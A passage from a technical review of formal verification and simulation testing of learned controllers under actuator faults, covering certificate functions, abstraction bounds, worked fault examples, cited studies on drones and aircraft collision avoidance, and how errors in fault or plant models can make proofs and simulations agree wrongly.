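it falls at every state in between as well. With L_V = 2, L_f = 1, L_π = 4 and τ = 0.001, the necessary margin is 0.012. A jumpier policy with L_π = 40 would need a grid seven times as fine in every dimension for the same margin. Training therefore penalises large Lipschitz constants.

The program bounds the expected value of V by dividing the range of the noise into intervals, finding the highest V that each interval can lead to, and weighting these values by the intervals' probabilities. The final check does not rely on the random samples used in training, so the bound is verified.

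Žikelić and colleagues certified success probabilities of at least 93.3% for a system with two state variables, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. Success means reaching the target without entering an unsafe state, so the probability of entering an unsafe state is at most 6.7%, 7.9% and 9.6%, respectively. These bounds hold for unlimited time, whereas Bacci and Parker's cover seven steps.

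A second experiment matters more to someone who already has a policy. The team trained three policies briefly, froze them, and searched for a V for each, but all three searches failed. When the program could also change the policy, it certified 96.7% and 80.9% for two of the tasks but still failed on the pendulum. The briefly trained policies may have been bad, since you can't tell from a failed search whether a policy is dangerous or its certificate is just hard to find. Still, an engineer with a finished walking policy may have to retrain it to certify it.

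### How large the certified systems are

With a certificate function, the computation needed for verification no longer grows with the horizon, but it still grows with the number of state variables because the check runs over a grid. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) puts the number of grid points at about (L/c)^d for d variables, where c is the precision. This is the same exponential growth as in a full abstraction grid.

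Later work has extended the method more than it has increased the size of the systems. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends it from discrete to continuous time, and its examples include a neural policy on a pendulum. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) certifies random systems with three to five state variables. For some of them, including the three-variable Lorenz system, it trains the policy and certificate together. A brief search found no larger random system with a learned certificate from 2025 or 2026, but one may exist.

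The size of V's network is a separate limit on what can be verified. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks larger networks than earlier exact methods could by bounding the network and its slopes between linear functions. Its plant models contain no randomness, so the result is a region in which the machine can always be kept, not a probability of staying there.

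Splitting a long task into stages can make it easier to handle. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) certifies a separate policy for each stage and combines the results. The guaranteed probabilities multiply, so four stages certified at 95% each give only 81% for the whole task. Each stage also still includes all the machine's state variables.

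### Adding the fault as a mode

Like MOSAIC's fault model, the simplest certificates keep no record of earlier steps. To cover a motor that stays dead, engineers can add a mode m to the state, such as "healthy" or "motor 1 dead", and give each mode its own version of V. The fourth property becomes

Σ P(m, m′) · E[V(x′, m′)] ≤ V(x, m),

where the sum runs over the modes m′ that can come next, P(m, m′) is the probability of moving to each, and x′ is the state that the plant in mode m reaches. With one motor that dies with probability λ per step, there are two conditions:

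- while healthy, (1 − λ)·E[V(x′, healthy)] + λ·E[V(x′, dead)] ≤ V(x, healthy);
- once dead, E[V(x′, dead)] ≤ V(x, dead), with x′ calculated for three working rotors.

The policy doesn't need to take the mode as an input. V is part of the proof and never runs on the drone, so it may depend on a fault that no sensor can measure. The output of a fault detector, like a policy's memory, counts as part of x. Adding a transition from "dead" back to "healthy" is enough to model an intermittent fault.

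By Ville's inequality, q·V(x, dead) is an upper limit on the probability of a crash from state x once the motor has died. If the policy always crashes on three rotors, V(x, dead) must be at least 1/q everywhere. The first condition then forces V to fall during healthy flight to make up for the constant risk of jumping to that level. No V can give a bound below the true crash probability, which in this case is roughly the probability that the motor dies during the flight. If λ is one in ten million per step and a flight lasts ten minutes at 200 steps a second, the bound can't be much below 1.2%. If the policy recovered 95% of the time wherever the fault struck, a bound near 0.06% would be possible.

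Engineers can separate fault tolerance from the rarity of the fault by starting the proof in the dead mode, where the motor has already failed. The failure rate λ then no longer appears in the proof, but the starting states must include every state in which the motor might fail. For a drone in fast forward flight, that set is much larger than the set of take-off positions.

A single V can also cover all modes. If its expected value never rises under either the healthy or the damaged plant model, the bound holds no matter when the fault occurs, even if λ is unknown. However, *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that a common certificate often doesn't exist or gives a poor bound, and proves a bound with one certificate per mode instead. Its transition rates may depend on the state, so a motor could be modeled as failing more often under heavy load.

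Adding a mode increases computation much less than adding a state variable. A quadcopter that may lose any one rotor has five modes, which multiplies the computation by about five. Partial loss of effectiveness requires more computation because its severity is continuous. Each rotor's severity adds a state variable, and with ten grid points per variable, the four added variables multiply the computation by 10,000.

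### Published work on faulty actuators

The same brief search found no published certificate for a learned policy under lasting actuator failure. The mode-based theory existed by 2021, so the size of the machines and their policies is a more likely obstacle than the mathematics.

*Feasibility-Guided Safety-Aware Model Predictive Control for Jump Markov Linear Systems* (Laouar, Ho and colleagues, 2023) treats rotor failures as random changes of mode on a simulated hexacopter, where any rotor may fail. The controller, which isn't learned, plans a sequence of commands at every step using a linear model of the drone for each mode, then carries out the first command. A barrier function β, positive where the drone is safe, may shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step, so the planned path can approach a wall only gradually.

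Because the hexacopter may not detect a failed rotor at once, the plan has to use the same commands in all modes for its first h steps. A policy without a fault detector has to do this for the whole flight. There may be no sequence of commands that is safe in every mode if h is large and the hexacopter is close to a wall, but if h is small, the hexacopter may fly into a state from which the next plan fails. Laouar and colleagues therefore search at every step for the largest h that still allows a plan, and report that this improves safety in simulation. Their formal results cover when a safe plan exists, but not how often the hexacopter crashes.

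*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proving safety for a learned controller with a weakened actuator. A shield is a program that overrides the learned controller's command whenever it could lead to an unsafe state. In one example, a train has to stop before a fixed point, and its actual acceleration is θ·u + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown constants. This form covers many of the fault models in Stolte's survey, with θ as the remaining effectiveness and φ as the offset.

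The shield works with limits on θ and φ. If full braking is B, the train can count on braking at θ_min·B − φ_max, so from speed v it needs a distance of

v² / (2·(θ_min·B − φ_max)).

At 20 metres per second with B = 1 metre per second squared, healthy brakes stop the train in 200 metres. If the only known limits are that θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.1, the shield has to allow 286 metres. The program tightens these limits by comparing measured accelerations under different commands, and it includes the measurement noise in the overall probability of error. An engineer uses a proof assistant to prove once that the braking rule is safe for any correct limits.

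The proof requires θ to be positive and constant, so it does not cover a dead brake, where θ = 0, or a brake that fades during the journey. The shield's limits on θ can only tighten. If the shield has established that θ is at least 0.95 and the brake then drops to half strength, the lower limit stays at 0.95.

*Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) deals with arbitrary actuator behaviour. An attacker controls some of the actuators, and the remaining ones have to keep the system safe whatever signal the attacker sends. The guarantee would also cover a stuck or dead actuator, since that is one such signal. But the healthy actuators must be strong enough to counter the worst signal, which on a quadcopter would mean counteracting a rotor stuck at full thrust. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024)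 is the closest match by name, but it trains barrier functions for false sensor readings, with actuators that work normally.

Another way to use certificates is to prove a simple backup controller safe and switch to it when the learned policy gets into trouble. Ville's inequality gives a rule for when to switch. If the backup has a certificate V with q = 1%, and the switch always happens while V is at most 5, the failure probability after the switch is at most 5%.

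*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, March 2026) uses model checking to analyse such a switch, with delays as the faults. In the basic design, the learned agent acts if an observation arrives within a time t. Otherwise, a backup such as a rule-based controller takes over. The program turns this logic into a Markov decision process and looks for values of t that guarantee the safety requirements and, among those, the ones that give the best performance. Covering a dead motor would require replacing the timer with a fault detector and adding probabilities for missed faults and false alarms to the model.

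### When the fault comes after certification

A certificate is valid for the plant model used in its proof. Several recent methods try to preserve it when something changes later, and they differ in which changes they allow.

Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, assume that the plant may behave in any way at all within a known set of states and exactly as before elsewhere. The old certificate then still proves a bound of

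max(q, 1/V_min),

where V_min is the lowest value of V in the changed set, provided that it is at least 1. The argument is that the machine rarely gets to states with a high V, so whatever happens there matters little. In their example, a robot crosses a warehouse with a guarantee of 88%, and after an obstacle appears in another room, 70% remains. Calculating this took about a thousandth of the computation of a new certificate.

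A dead motor changes the plant in every state, including the starting states, where V is at most 1, so the formula leaves no useful guarantee. A cap on motor power, however, changes nothing while the policy commands less than the cap. The proof uses only the commands that the policy gives, so it should still apply under the cap. If V is at least 20 wherever the policy commands more than 80% of a motor's power, a bound of 5% would still hold under an 80% cap, no matter when the cap begins. Lutz and colleagues didn't test this case.

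*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that handles a new obstacle by drawing a box around it and repairing the certificate inside the box. If that fails, the program also adjusts the policy there, and as a last resort it retrains both within the box. It then checks that V cannot rise above the safe level when the machine enters or leaves the box. This worked for all five new obstacles on four benchmarks, within tens of seconds on average, and was 17.3 times as fast as retraining from scratch in the cases where retraining succeeded. The repair relies on a deterministic plant model that doesn't change, so it doesn't apply to a failed actuator, and tens of seconds would also be far too long for a falling drone.

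A controller can instead learn the change in flight. In *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026), a network predicts the difference between the plant model and the measured motion, and conformal prediction bounds the prediction's error. The program collects recent errors, gives newer ones more weight and sets D to the error size that a proportion 1 − α of them don't exceed. A hundred times a second, the controller picks the command closest to the desired one that keeps the drone safe for every difference within D of the prediction. Pan and colleagues flew a 38-gram quadcopter this way between two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second.

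The model fits wind better than it fits a weak motor. Its unknown difference may depend on the state and on time but not on the command, whereas a motor that has lost 20% of its thrust falls short by 0.56 newtons in a hover at 2.8 newtons and by twice as much at full effort. The controller would choose a correction assuming that the motor delivers all of it. The prediction network updates twice a second and D ten times a second, so both still reflect the healthy drone just after a sudden fault. The conformal inequality also covers only one prediction at a time. With α = 5%, it allows one value of D in twenty to be too small, which at ten values a second is one every two seconds, so by itself it doesn't establish safety over a whole flight with 95% confidence.

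Henzinger and colleagues check the certificate during operation, and only for states the machine could soon reach, so they don't need a grid over the whole state space.

| Work | What may change | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | the actuator's constant gain and offset, unknown in advance | positive gain, correct initial limits, known noise distribution |
| Lutz and colleagues | anything within a known set of states | an unchanged plant elsewhere, V of at least 1 in the changed set |
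| Lv and colleagues | the unsafe region | a known, unchanged plant without randomness |
| Pan and colleagues | forces that depend on state and time | smooth motion, a valid error limit, a safe command that the actuators can deliver |
| Henzinger and colleagues | the states that need checking | a predicted region that contains the real motion, and a check that finishes before the next observation |

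For a dead rotor, the last assumption about the predicted region is the critical one. A region calculated for four working rotors won't contain the motion of a drone with three, so the check could pass while the drone is toppling.

Engineers can avoid this time pressure by preparing for each fault before the flight. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) start from a failed proof, trace it back to earlier steps where a different command would have avoided the unsafe state, and change the policy only there. They repaired controllers for three small tasks with fixed plant models. Engineers could extend the procedure to a model of the damaged plant, but a policy that cannot detect the fault would give the repaired command on a healthy machine too. The repair would therefore have to pass the proof for both the healthy and the damaged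 plant.

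## Do proofs and simulations agree on the same controller?

A verified bound and a simulated failure rate usually differ, even for the same policy, plant model, fault model, starting states and horizon. Part of the gap arises because the bound covers the worst starting state, while the simulated rate is an average over starting states. Part may also arise because the proof is loose. An example small enough to solve by hand shows the size of each part.

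### Two steps on paper

The invented machine has one state variable, x, which doubles at every step unless the controller pushes back:

x′ = 2x + u.

The policy commands u = −1 if x is at least 0 and u = +1 otherwise. Each command has a 0.1 probability of being lost, independently of the others, in which case u = 0. The machine starts with x between 0.2 and 0.4 and fails if |x| exceeds 1 within two steps.

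Two commands allow four fault histories:

| First command | Second command | Probability | x after two steps | Starts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrives | arrives | 0.81 | 4x − 1 | none |
| arrives | lost | 0.09 | 4x − 2 | below 0.25 |
| lost | arrives | 0.09 | 4x − 1 | none |
| lost | lost | 0.01 | 4x | above 0.25 |

The failure probability is therefore 9% for every start below 0.25 and 1% for every start above it. At exactly 0.25 it is zero, because the machine ends on the limit, not beyond it. Starts closer to zero are riskier. From 0.2, the first push overshoots to −0.6, and if the second command is lost, x doubles to −1.2, which is beyond the limit.

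An abstraction treats the whole starting range as one box. If the first command arrives and the second is lost, the box ends up between −1.2 and −0.4, which overlaps the unsafe region. If both are lost, the box ends up between 0.8 and 1.6, which also overlaps it. Both histories therefore count as failures in the proof, so the bound is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

No start has a failure probability of 10%, because no start fails under both histories. The calculation gets 10% by combining the worst start for one history with the worst start for another. The boxes here contain no unreachable states, so this looseness is separate from the kind that builds up when a box surrounds a slanted set.

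Splitting the range at 0.25 removes it. The bounds become 0.09 and 0.01, and real starts reach both. A program that cuts boxes in half would need two cuts. The first, at 0.3, gives bounds of 0.10 and 0.01, and the second is at 0.25. Landing exactly on 0.25 is partly luck. If the range ran from 0.2 to 0.41, repeated halving would never do so. The highest bound would stay at 0.10 because some box would always contain starts on both sides of 0.25, but the share of starts in that box would shrink towards zero.

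### The same machine in simulation

Suppose that engineers draw the starts uniformly from the range. A quarter of them lie below 0.25, so the average failure probability is

0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03.

A test of 1,000 runs would produce about 30 failures. With 30 failures, the exact two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate would be 2.0% to 4.3%, well below both 9% and 10%.

The single-box bound and the test result differ by seven percentage points. One point comes from the loose proof, and refinement removes it. The other six are the difference between the worst start and the average start. More runs would only narrow the interval around the test result of 3%.

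Engineers can average the bounds, weighting each box by its share of the starts, and compare the result with the simulated average. After the split, both are 3%. For the cart-pole, Bacci plots how much of the starting region's volume has each level of bound, which is the information needed to compute such an average.

They can instead start all the runs in the worst box. With 1,000 starts below 0.25, they would see about 90 failures, and the interval would run from 7.3% to 11.0%. This would confirm that the high bound reflects a real risk, but the interval would be too wide to distinguish 9% from 10%. Working through the four fault histories from a single start at 0.22 gives a failure probability of exactly 9%, so the worst case must lie between 9% and 10% even before anyone splits the box.

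### A drone mission with rotor faults

*A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) applies both methods to a quadcopter with a conventional controller, not a learned one. In the simulated mission, the quadcopter searches a room of 4 by 7 metres for two objects and carries them to a drop site. The paper gives the probability of a rotor fault as 1% per minute. When a rotor fails, the controller immediately identifies it, switches off the opposite rotor and lands on the remaining two, so a rotor fault always ends the mission.

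The team first simulated 2,000 missions with detailed equations of motion. They also built a much coarser model, in which the drone crosses a grid at one square per second. They used the model checker PRISM to compute the lowest and highest values that this model allows.

| Quantity | Bounds from PRISM | 2,000 simulated missions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of mission success | 0.661 to 0.891 | 0.8750 |
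| Probability of an actuator fault during the mission | 0.018 to 0.041 | 0.0335 |
| Average mission time | 101.3 to 223.7 seconds | 137.2 seconds |

All three simulated values lie within the bounds, but none is a crash probability. (The paper's text gives the simulated success rate as "almost 80%", but its table and its comparison with PRISM use 0.8750.) Even mission success depends mostly on something other than faults, since only 67 of the 250 failed missions had an actuator fault. Most of the others failed because an object lay where the drone would overlook it, such as in a corner or already inside the drop zone.

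The bounds are wide partly because the coarse model is imprecise about time. It allows anything from 0 to 1 second for grasping an object, which takes 0.01 seconds in simulation. Ireland and colleagues suspect that this lets the modelled drone repeat some actions without any time passing. The imprecise timing also affects the bounds on the actuator fault. The coarse model's fault rate is 0.00018 per second, which gives a fault probability of 1.8% over the shortest average mission time and 4.0% over the longest. These figures match the published bounds almost exactly, so the fault bounds reflect little more than the range of average mission times.

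By the same arithmetic, a rate of 1% per minute and an average mission of 137.2 seconds should produce an actuator fault in about 2.3% of missions, or 46 of 2,000. The simulation had 67 (3.35%), which chance alone would produce only about once in 500 such tests. The average time may leave out some missions, or the simulated drone may have lost rotors more often than the stated rate implies. The comparison with PRISM couldn't reveal the discrepancy because PRISM's bounds contain both percentages. Ireland and colleagues did check the rate of a different fault, which they had set to occur in 5% of start-ups, and found that it occurred in 4.84% of more than 4,000.

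PRISM's bounds are also proved only for the grid model. The team did not prove that the grid model covers everything the detailed simulation can do, and left that to future work. Without that proof, a simulated value outside the bounds might only have meant that the grid described the drone poorly.

The bounds on success may not describe a worst case, either. The team built a separate grid model for each placement of the objects but published a single pair of bounds. In the detailed simulation, an object that starts inside the drop zone always makes the mission fail, so the lowest success probability over all placements would be zero, not 0.661. The published figures may be averages over placements, or the grid model may treat such objects differently.

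### Aircraft collision avoidance

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) reports verified bounds and simulation results for a learned controller on the same plant model. The controller advises a pilot to climb, descend or carry on when another aircraft approaches. It consists of nine neural networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five layers of 25 units. The system fails if there is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The controller gives one advisory per second, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

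The model contains no broken actuator, but the aircraft often doesn't follow its instructions. It responds to each advisory one second late, and after any advisory to change or limit its vertical speed, it accelerates in the wrong direction with probability 0.2. Accelerating the wrong way is in effect a transient fault, and a more severe one than a lost command. The other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, each with probability one third.

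| Situation 40 seconds before loss of horizontal separation | Verified bound on a near collision |
|---|---|
| Both aircraft in level flight | 4.73% |
| Own aircraft climbing at 60 feet per second, other aircraft level | 4.62% |
| Both climbing at 60 feet per second | 4.37% |
| Any state in the model | 6.05% |

The highest bound is for a small cell of states in which both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. The whole calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

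The team also ran 1,000 simulations from various points in the state space. They plotted the resulting frequencies but didn't give the numbers, so there is no simulated figure to compare with the 4.73%. In the plot for level flight, the verified bound is at or above the highest simulated frequency at every value of remaining time, and Katz and colleagues describe the curves as close.

This comparison uses the highest bound and the highest simulated frequency, so it avoids the mismatch between worst and average starts, but its precision is limited. If the true probability from some start were 4.73%, 1,000 runs would produce about 47 near collisions, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 6.2%. Simulations of this size could reveal a badly wrong bound, but they couldn't show whether the bound is off by one percentage point.

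A smaller version of the problem, in which the other aircraft starts out descending at 90 feet per second, shows how far a valid bound can be from the truth:

| Cells | Computing time | Verified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 seconds | 100% |
| 690,000 | 218 seconds | 100% |
| 2.3 million | 565 seconds | 37.2% |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 seconds | 3.05% |
| 12 million | 6,336 seconds | 2.68% |

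The policy and the plant model are the same in every row. The program splits a cell when the cells it may lead to have very different bounds, as in the cut at 0.25, and it does this millions of times. The first two rows give a bound of 100% for a controller that comes too close to the other aircraft in at most 2.68% of cases. The last step took four times as long as the one before and lowered the bound by only 0.37 percentage points, so the earlier steps had probably removed most of the looseness that was easy to remove.

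The proof covers 40 steps, compared with seven for Bacci and Parker's cart-pole, which also had four continuous state variables. Katz and colleagues cover the whole state space with cells and use the same cells at every step, so a longer horizon requires more passes over them instead of new boxes for each step. The drawback is that the program has to cover states that the aircraft may never reach.

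Early in the work, the proof also exposed an error in how the team had generated the policy. They say the error would otherwise have been easy to overlook.

### Certificates trained with simulated frequencies

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses certificate functions instead of cells. It tests neural controllers on four small benchmarks with two to four state variables, including a cart-pole and a pendulum. The disturbance is a random error in the sensor readings, and the actuators never fail.

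They first look for a proof that the machine never fails. If they can't find one, they compute limits on the probability that it stays safe. A single failed simulation would refute a proof that failure is impossible, but no such conflict occurred. With sensor errors of up to 0.03, for example, the cart-pole failed in 207 simulated runs, and they found no proof.

With errors of up to 0.01, the cart-pole never failed in simulation, but the ordinary search found no certificate. Zhi and colleagues then proved the policy safe with a weaker condition, which requires only that two safe steps in a row guarantee a safe third one (by the certificate's measure of safety). The first type of certificate had been too strict to show this. The same thing happened on one of the other benchmarks.

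For the probabilities, Zhi and colleagues drew 10,000 starts, computed a bound for each and averaged the bounds. They then simulated 10,000 runs from each start. The bounds and the simulated frequencies are therefore averages over the same starts, as in the weighted average for the paper example. They report that the bounds enclose the simulated frequencies on all four benchmarks, but they plot both as curves and give no numbers.

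The closeness of these curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team used the simulations to train the certificates. Training penalises a certificate when the safety probability it guarantees is lower than the simulated frequency. By the team's measure, this improved the guaranteed probabilities by 47.5% on average. The bound is still sound, because a separate check must accept the certificate. But the penalty disappears once the bound reaches the simulated frequency, so training does little to raise the bound further. Katz and colleagues computed their bounds without using the simulations, so their comparison is the more independent test.

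Zhi and colleagues also claim limits in the other direction, which say that the failure probability is at least a certain value. Such limits could show whether a high bound is loose. For unlimited time, however, the printed conditions can't all hold. They require a function B, never negative, that

- is at least ε at every start;
- is at most ε′, a smaller number, in every unsafe state;
- is at most γ times its own expected next value in every safe state, with γ below 1.

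By the last condition, the highest value of B among safe states is at most γ times its highest value anywhere. So unless B is zero in all safe states, its highest value occurs in an unsafe state, where it is at most ε′. Either way, B is below ε at every starting state, which contradicts the first condition. The appendix uses the same conditions for training and checking, so the error is more than a misprint in one line. A program that applied these conditions correctly would reject every candidate, so the published curves for this limit need another justification.

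The upper limit on the failure probability, which a safety argument needs, uses a different, consistent set of conditions. The printed formula for checking these conditions omits the probability density of the sensor noise. This is probably a notation error, but if the program also omitted the density, it could accept invalid certificates.

### Reading a disagreement

The simulated failure rate is usually far below the verified bound. The bound may be loose, the test may average over many easy starting states, or both. Engineers can check which by simulating from the box of starting states with the highest bound. If the policy fails there about as often as the bound allows, the risk is real but confined to a small part of the starting region. If it fails much less often, they can split the box and recompute the bound. A large drop shows that the earlier bound was loose.

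A high bound may also be correct but not caused by the policy. In Bacci's bouncing-ball benchmark, for example, the piston can't reach the ball in time from some states, whatever the policy does.

A simulated rate above the bound needs more attention, but the engineers first have to rule out chance. If the bound is 10%, 110 failures in 1,000 runs could easily be due to chance, because a policy that fails exactly 10% of the time would produce at least that many in about 16% of such tests. It would produce 130 or more in only about 0.1% of them. Engineers who compare many boxes separately need stronger evidence for each one, as they do when they repeatedly check candidate policies.

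If the excess is too large to be due to chance, and the proof covers the simulated starting states and horizon, then either the proof or the simulation contains a mistake, or the two describe different models.

Two models can differ in a detail as small as the meaning of "lost command". In the paper example, a lost command produced no push. Some actuators would instead hold the previous command, and Bacci and Parker's simplified model leaves the whole state unchanged for that step. With the same policy, starts and 10% loss probability, the three versions give these failure probabilities:

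| Effect of a lost command | Start below 0.25 | Start above 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| Previous command continues (no push before the first) | 9% | 10% | 9.75% |
| State stays the same | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the proof assumed an unchanged state and the simulator applied no push, the verified bound would be zero, so the first failed run would reveal the mismatch. A mismatch is harder to notice if the proof assumes no push and the simulator continues the command. The simulation would then produce about 98 failures in 1,000 runs, which is within the single-box bound of 10%. The mismatch shows up only after the box is split at 0.25. About 750 of the runs start above that point, where the verified bound is 1%, or seven or eight failures, but the simulation would produce about 75.

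## What happens when the fault model or the simulator is wrong?

Comparing a proof with a simulation reveals an error only if the error is in one and not the other. Engineers usually write one fault model and use it for both. If that model is wrong, the verified bound and the test result can agree even though the real machine fails far more often.

### A lost command that never comes back

In the previous section, the machine x′ = 2x + u lost each command with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Suppose commands are actually lost because a relay burns out. After the first lost command, the actuator is dead and u stays at zero.

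| First command | Second command | Probability if losses are independent | Probability if the actuator stays dead | Starts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrives | arrives | 0.81 | 0.81 | none |
| arrives | lost | 0.09 | 0.09 | below 0.25 |
| lost | arrives | 0.09 | 0 | none |
| lost | lost | 0.01 | 0.10 | above 0.25 |

From x = 0.3, the machine fails only if both commands are lost, which takes it to 0.6 and then to 1.2. The probability of that rises from 0.01 to 0.10. Starts below 0.25 still fail 9% of the time, so the average over uniform starts between 0.2 and 0.4 rises from 0.03 to

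0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.0975.

The refined bounds and the simulation agree because both assume independent losses, and more runs would only make the agreement look better. The real machine would fail about 98 times in 1,000 instead of the predicted 30, even though neither original calculation contained a mistake.

The looser bound of 10%, which comes from treating the whole range as one box, covers the true figure only by luck. The same calculation for an actuator that stays dead gives 19%, so a loose bound can't replace a margin against modelling errors.

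Counting failures on the real machine is a slow way to find this error. Thirty real runs would typically produce three failures, but a machine with a true failure rate of 3% would also produce at least three in about 6% of such tests. Examining the faults themselves is quicker. If losses were independent, the command after a lost one would arrive 90% of the time, so the chance that two lost commands would each be followed by another loss would be only 1%.

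### Five assumptions and the price of dropping them

Most of the calculations so far use some of the assumptions below. A proof can drop an assumption by covering the worst case over a range of values, and a test can drop it by drawing values at random.

| Assumption | What a proof can do | What a test can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults are independent | allow the worst dependence | simulate bursts and shared causes | higher bounds; tests need data on how faults cluster |
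| Severity is known | cover a range of severities | draw the severity at random | larger boxes; test results depend on the range drawn |
| One fault at a time | add a mode for each combination | draw combinations at random | many modes; few runs per combination |
| The damaged plant is known exactly | add a bounded disturbance | vary the simulator's parameters | error that grows with each step; tests miss effects that the simulator lacks |
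| The state is measured perfectly | let the policy see any nearby state | add sensor errors | more boxes with several possible commands; few extra runs |

For the small machine, the guarantee is still useful without the assumption that command losses are independent. If engineers know only that each command is lost 10% of the time, the probability of losing both could be anything from 0 to 10%. The worst case for a start above 0.25 is therefore 10%. It is also 10% for a start below 0.25, because the first command might arrive every time the second is lost.

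Not knowing the fault's severity matters even less here. Suppose commands always arrive but the actuator has lost a share d of its force, so x′ = 2x + (1 − d)·u. A proof can show that the machine never fails within two steps for any d up to 0.8, even if d changes between the steps. At d = 0.8, a start at 0.4 moves to 0.6 and then to exactly 1.0, which is still allowed. A test that draws a constant d uniformly between 0 and 0.5 would find no failures, but one that draws it between 0 and 1 would find failures in 7.5% of runs. The test result therefore depends on the range somebody chose for d, whereas the proof establishes that failures within two steps are possible only when d exceeds 0.8.

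Combinations of faults are harder for both methods to cover. On Castan and Olivarez-Mendez's floating robot, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight thrusters and 81 ways to assign the three fault types to them, which gives 5,670 combinations without counting differences in severity. Their 5,120 runs per condition average less than one run per combination. That is enough to estimate an average success rate, but some combinations could still always fail. A proof with one mode per combination would cover them all, but it would take thousands of times the computation needed for a single mode.

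Assuming one fault at a time also ignores linked failures. If each of a drone's four rotors fails independently in one flight in 1,000, two or more fail in about six flights per million. If one rotor fault in twenty also involves a second rotor, because a broken blade hits the neighbouring rotor or the two share a damaged cable, two or more fail in about 200 flights per million.

Errors in the plant model weaken a proof the most because they accumulate. Suppose the small machine's next state can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. Each step doubles the existing error and can add another 0.1, so the state may be off by 0.3 after two steps and by more than 100 after ten. From x = 0.3 with independent losses, the history "arrives, lost" ended safely at −0.8 without this error but may now end at −1.1, so the bound for that start rises from 1% to 10%. In real machines, working feedback usually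 corrects such errors, but a dead actuator removes that feedback.

Measurement errors matter only where they could change the command. The small machine's policy depends only on the sign of x, and x is at least 0.2 from zero whenever the policy chooses a command, so any measurement error below 0.2 is harmless. Neural policies have more complicated decision boundaries, so errors far smaller than that can change the command. The error range should also be that of the damaged machine, because a drone that spins two or three times a second probably measures its position less accurately than one in steady hover.

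A controller can use several models and discard the wrong ones, instead of relying on one model with wide ranges. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and a program that checks whether observed motion fits the model. The controller takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model. When the observed motion doesn't fit a model, the controller drops that model and has more actions to choose from. The learning algorithm can also favour actions that would rule models out.

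The guarantee requires that one of the candidate models is accurate and that in every state at least one action is safe under all the remaining models. For a drone, the candidates might be "healthy", "motor 1 at 80%" and "motor 1 dead". If the drone took off healthy, the controller would soon discard the other two, and if motor 1 then died, the accurate model would be gone. The set would need to include a model in which the motor may die at any time. Healthy flight never contradicts that model, so the controller would never discard it and could take only actions that leave the drone able to survive the failure. A quadcopter near the ground may have no such action.

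### A crash without a reported actuator fault

Some errors lie outside any list of actuator faults. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter jet under development for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to its manufacturer, General Atomics (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026), a safety review traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and test flights had resumed by 21 May.

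The available accounts do not describe the autopilot as learned. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that it was a new, high-performance design for this prototype. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot is also separate from the "AI pilot", the mission software that gives the flight software its instructions.

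The public statements don't describe how the wrong values affected the flight, but a quadcopter example shows why such an error is hard to catch with a fault model. If the drone is 20% heavier than its controller assumes, every newton of thrust produces 17% less acceleration than expected. This resembles a partial loss of effectiveness in all four rotors at once. A fault model that allows only one faulty rotor at a time excludes this case. If the centre of gravity is not where the controller assumes, the difference adds a constant turning effect, much like an actuator with an offset. If the proof and the simulator take the wrong weight from the same file, neither will reveal the error.

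### Measuring the gap

Engineers can measure how far a plant model is from the real machine and add the difference to the model as a disturbance. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a testbed at Georgia Tech, and for a four-legged robot. Their model of both machines is a unicycle, which can only drive along its heading and turn. The procedure has four steps:

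1. Send the robot to a random position and record the state in which it arrives.
2. Give it a random command and record its state one model step later, which is 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots and 0.1 seconds for the four-legged one.
3. Calculate the distance between this state and the model's prediction.
4. Repeat, and take the largest distance as the gap Λ.

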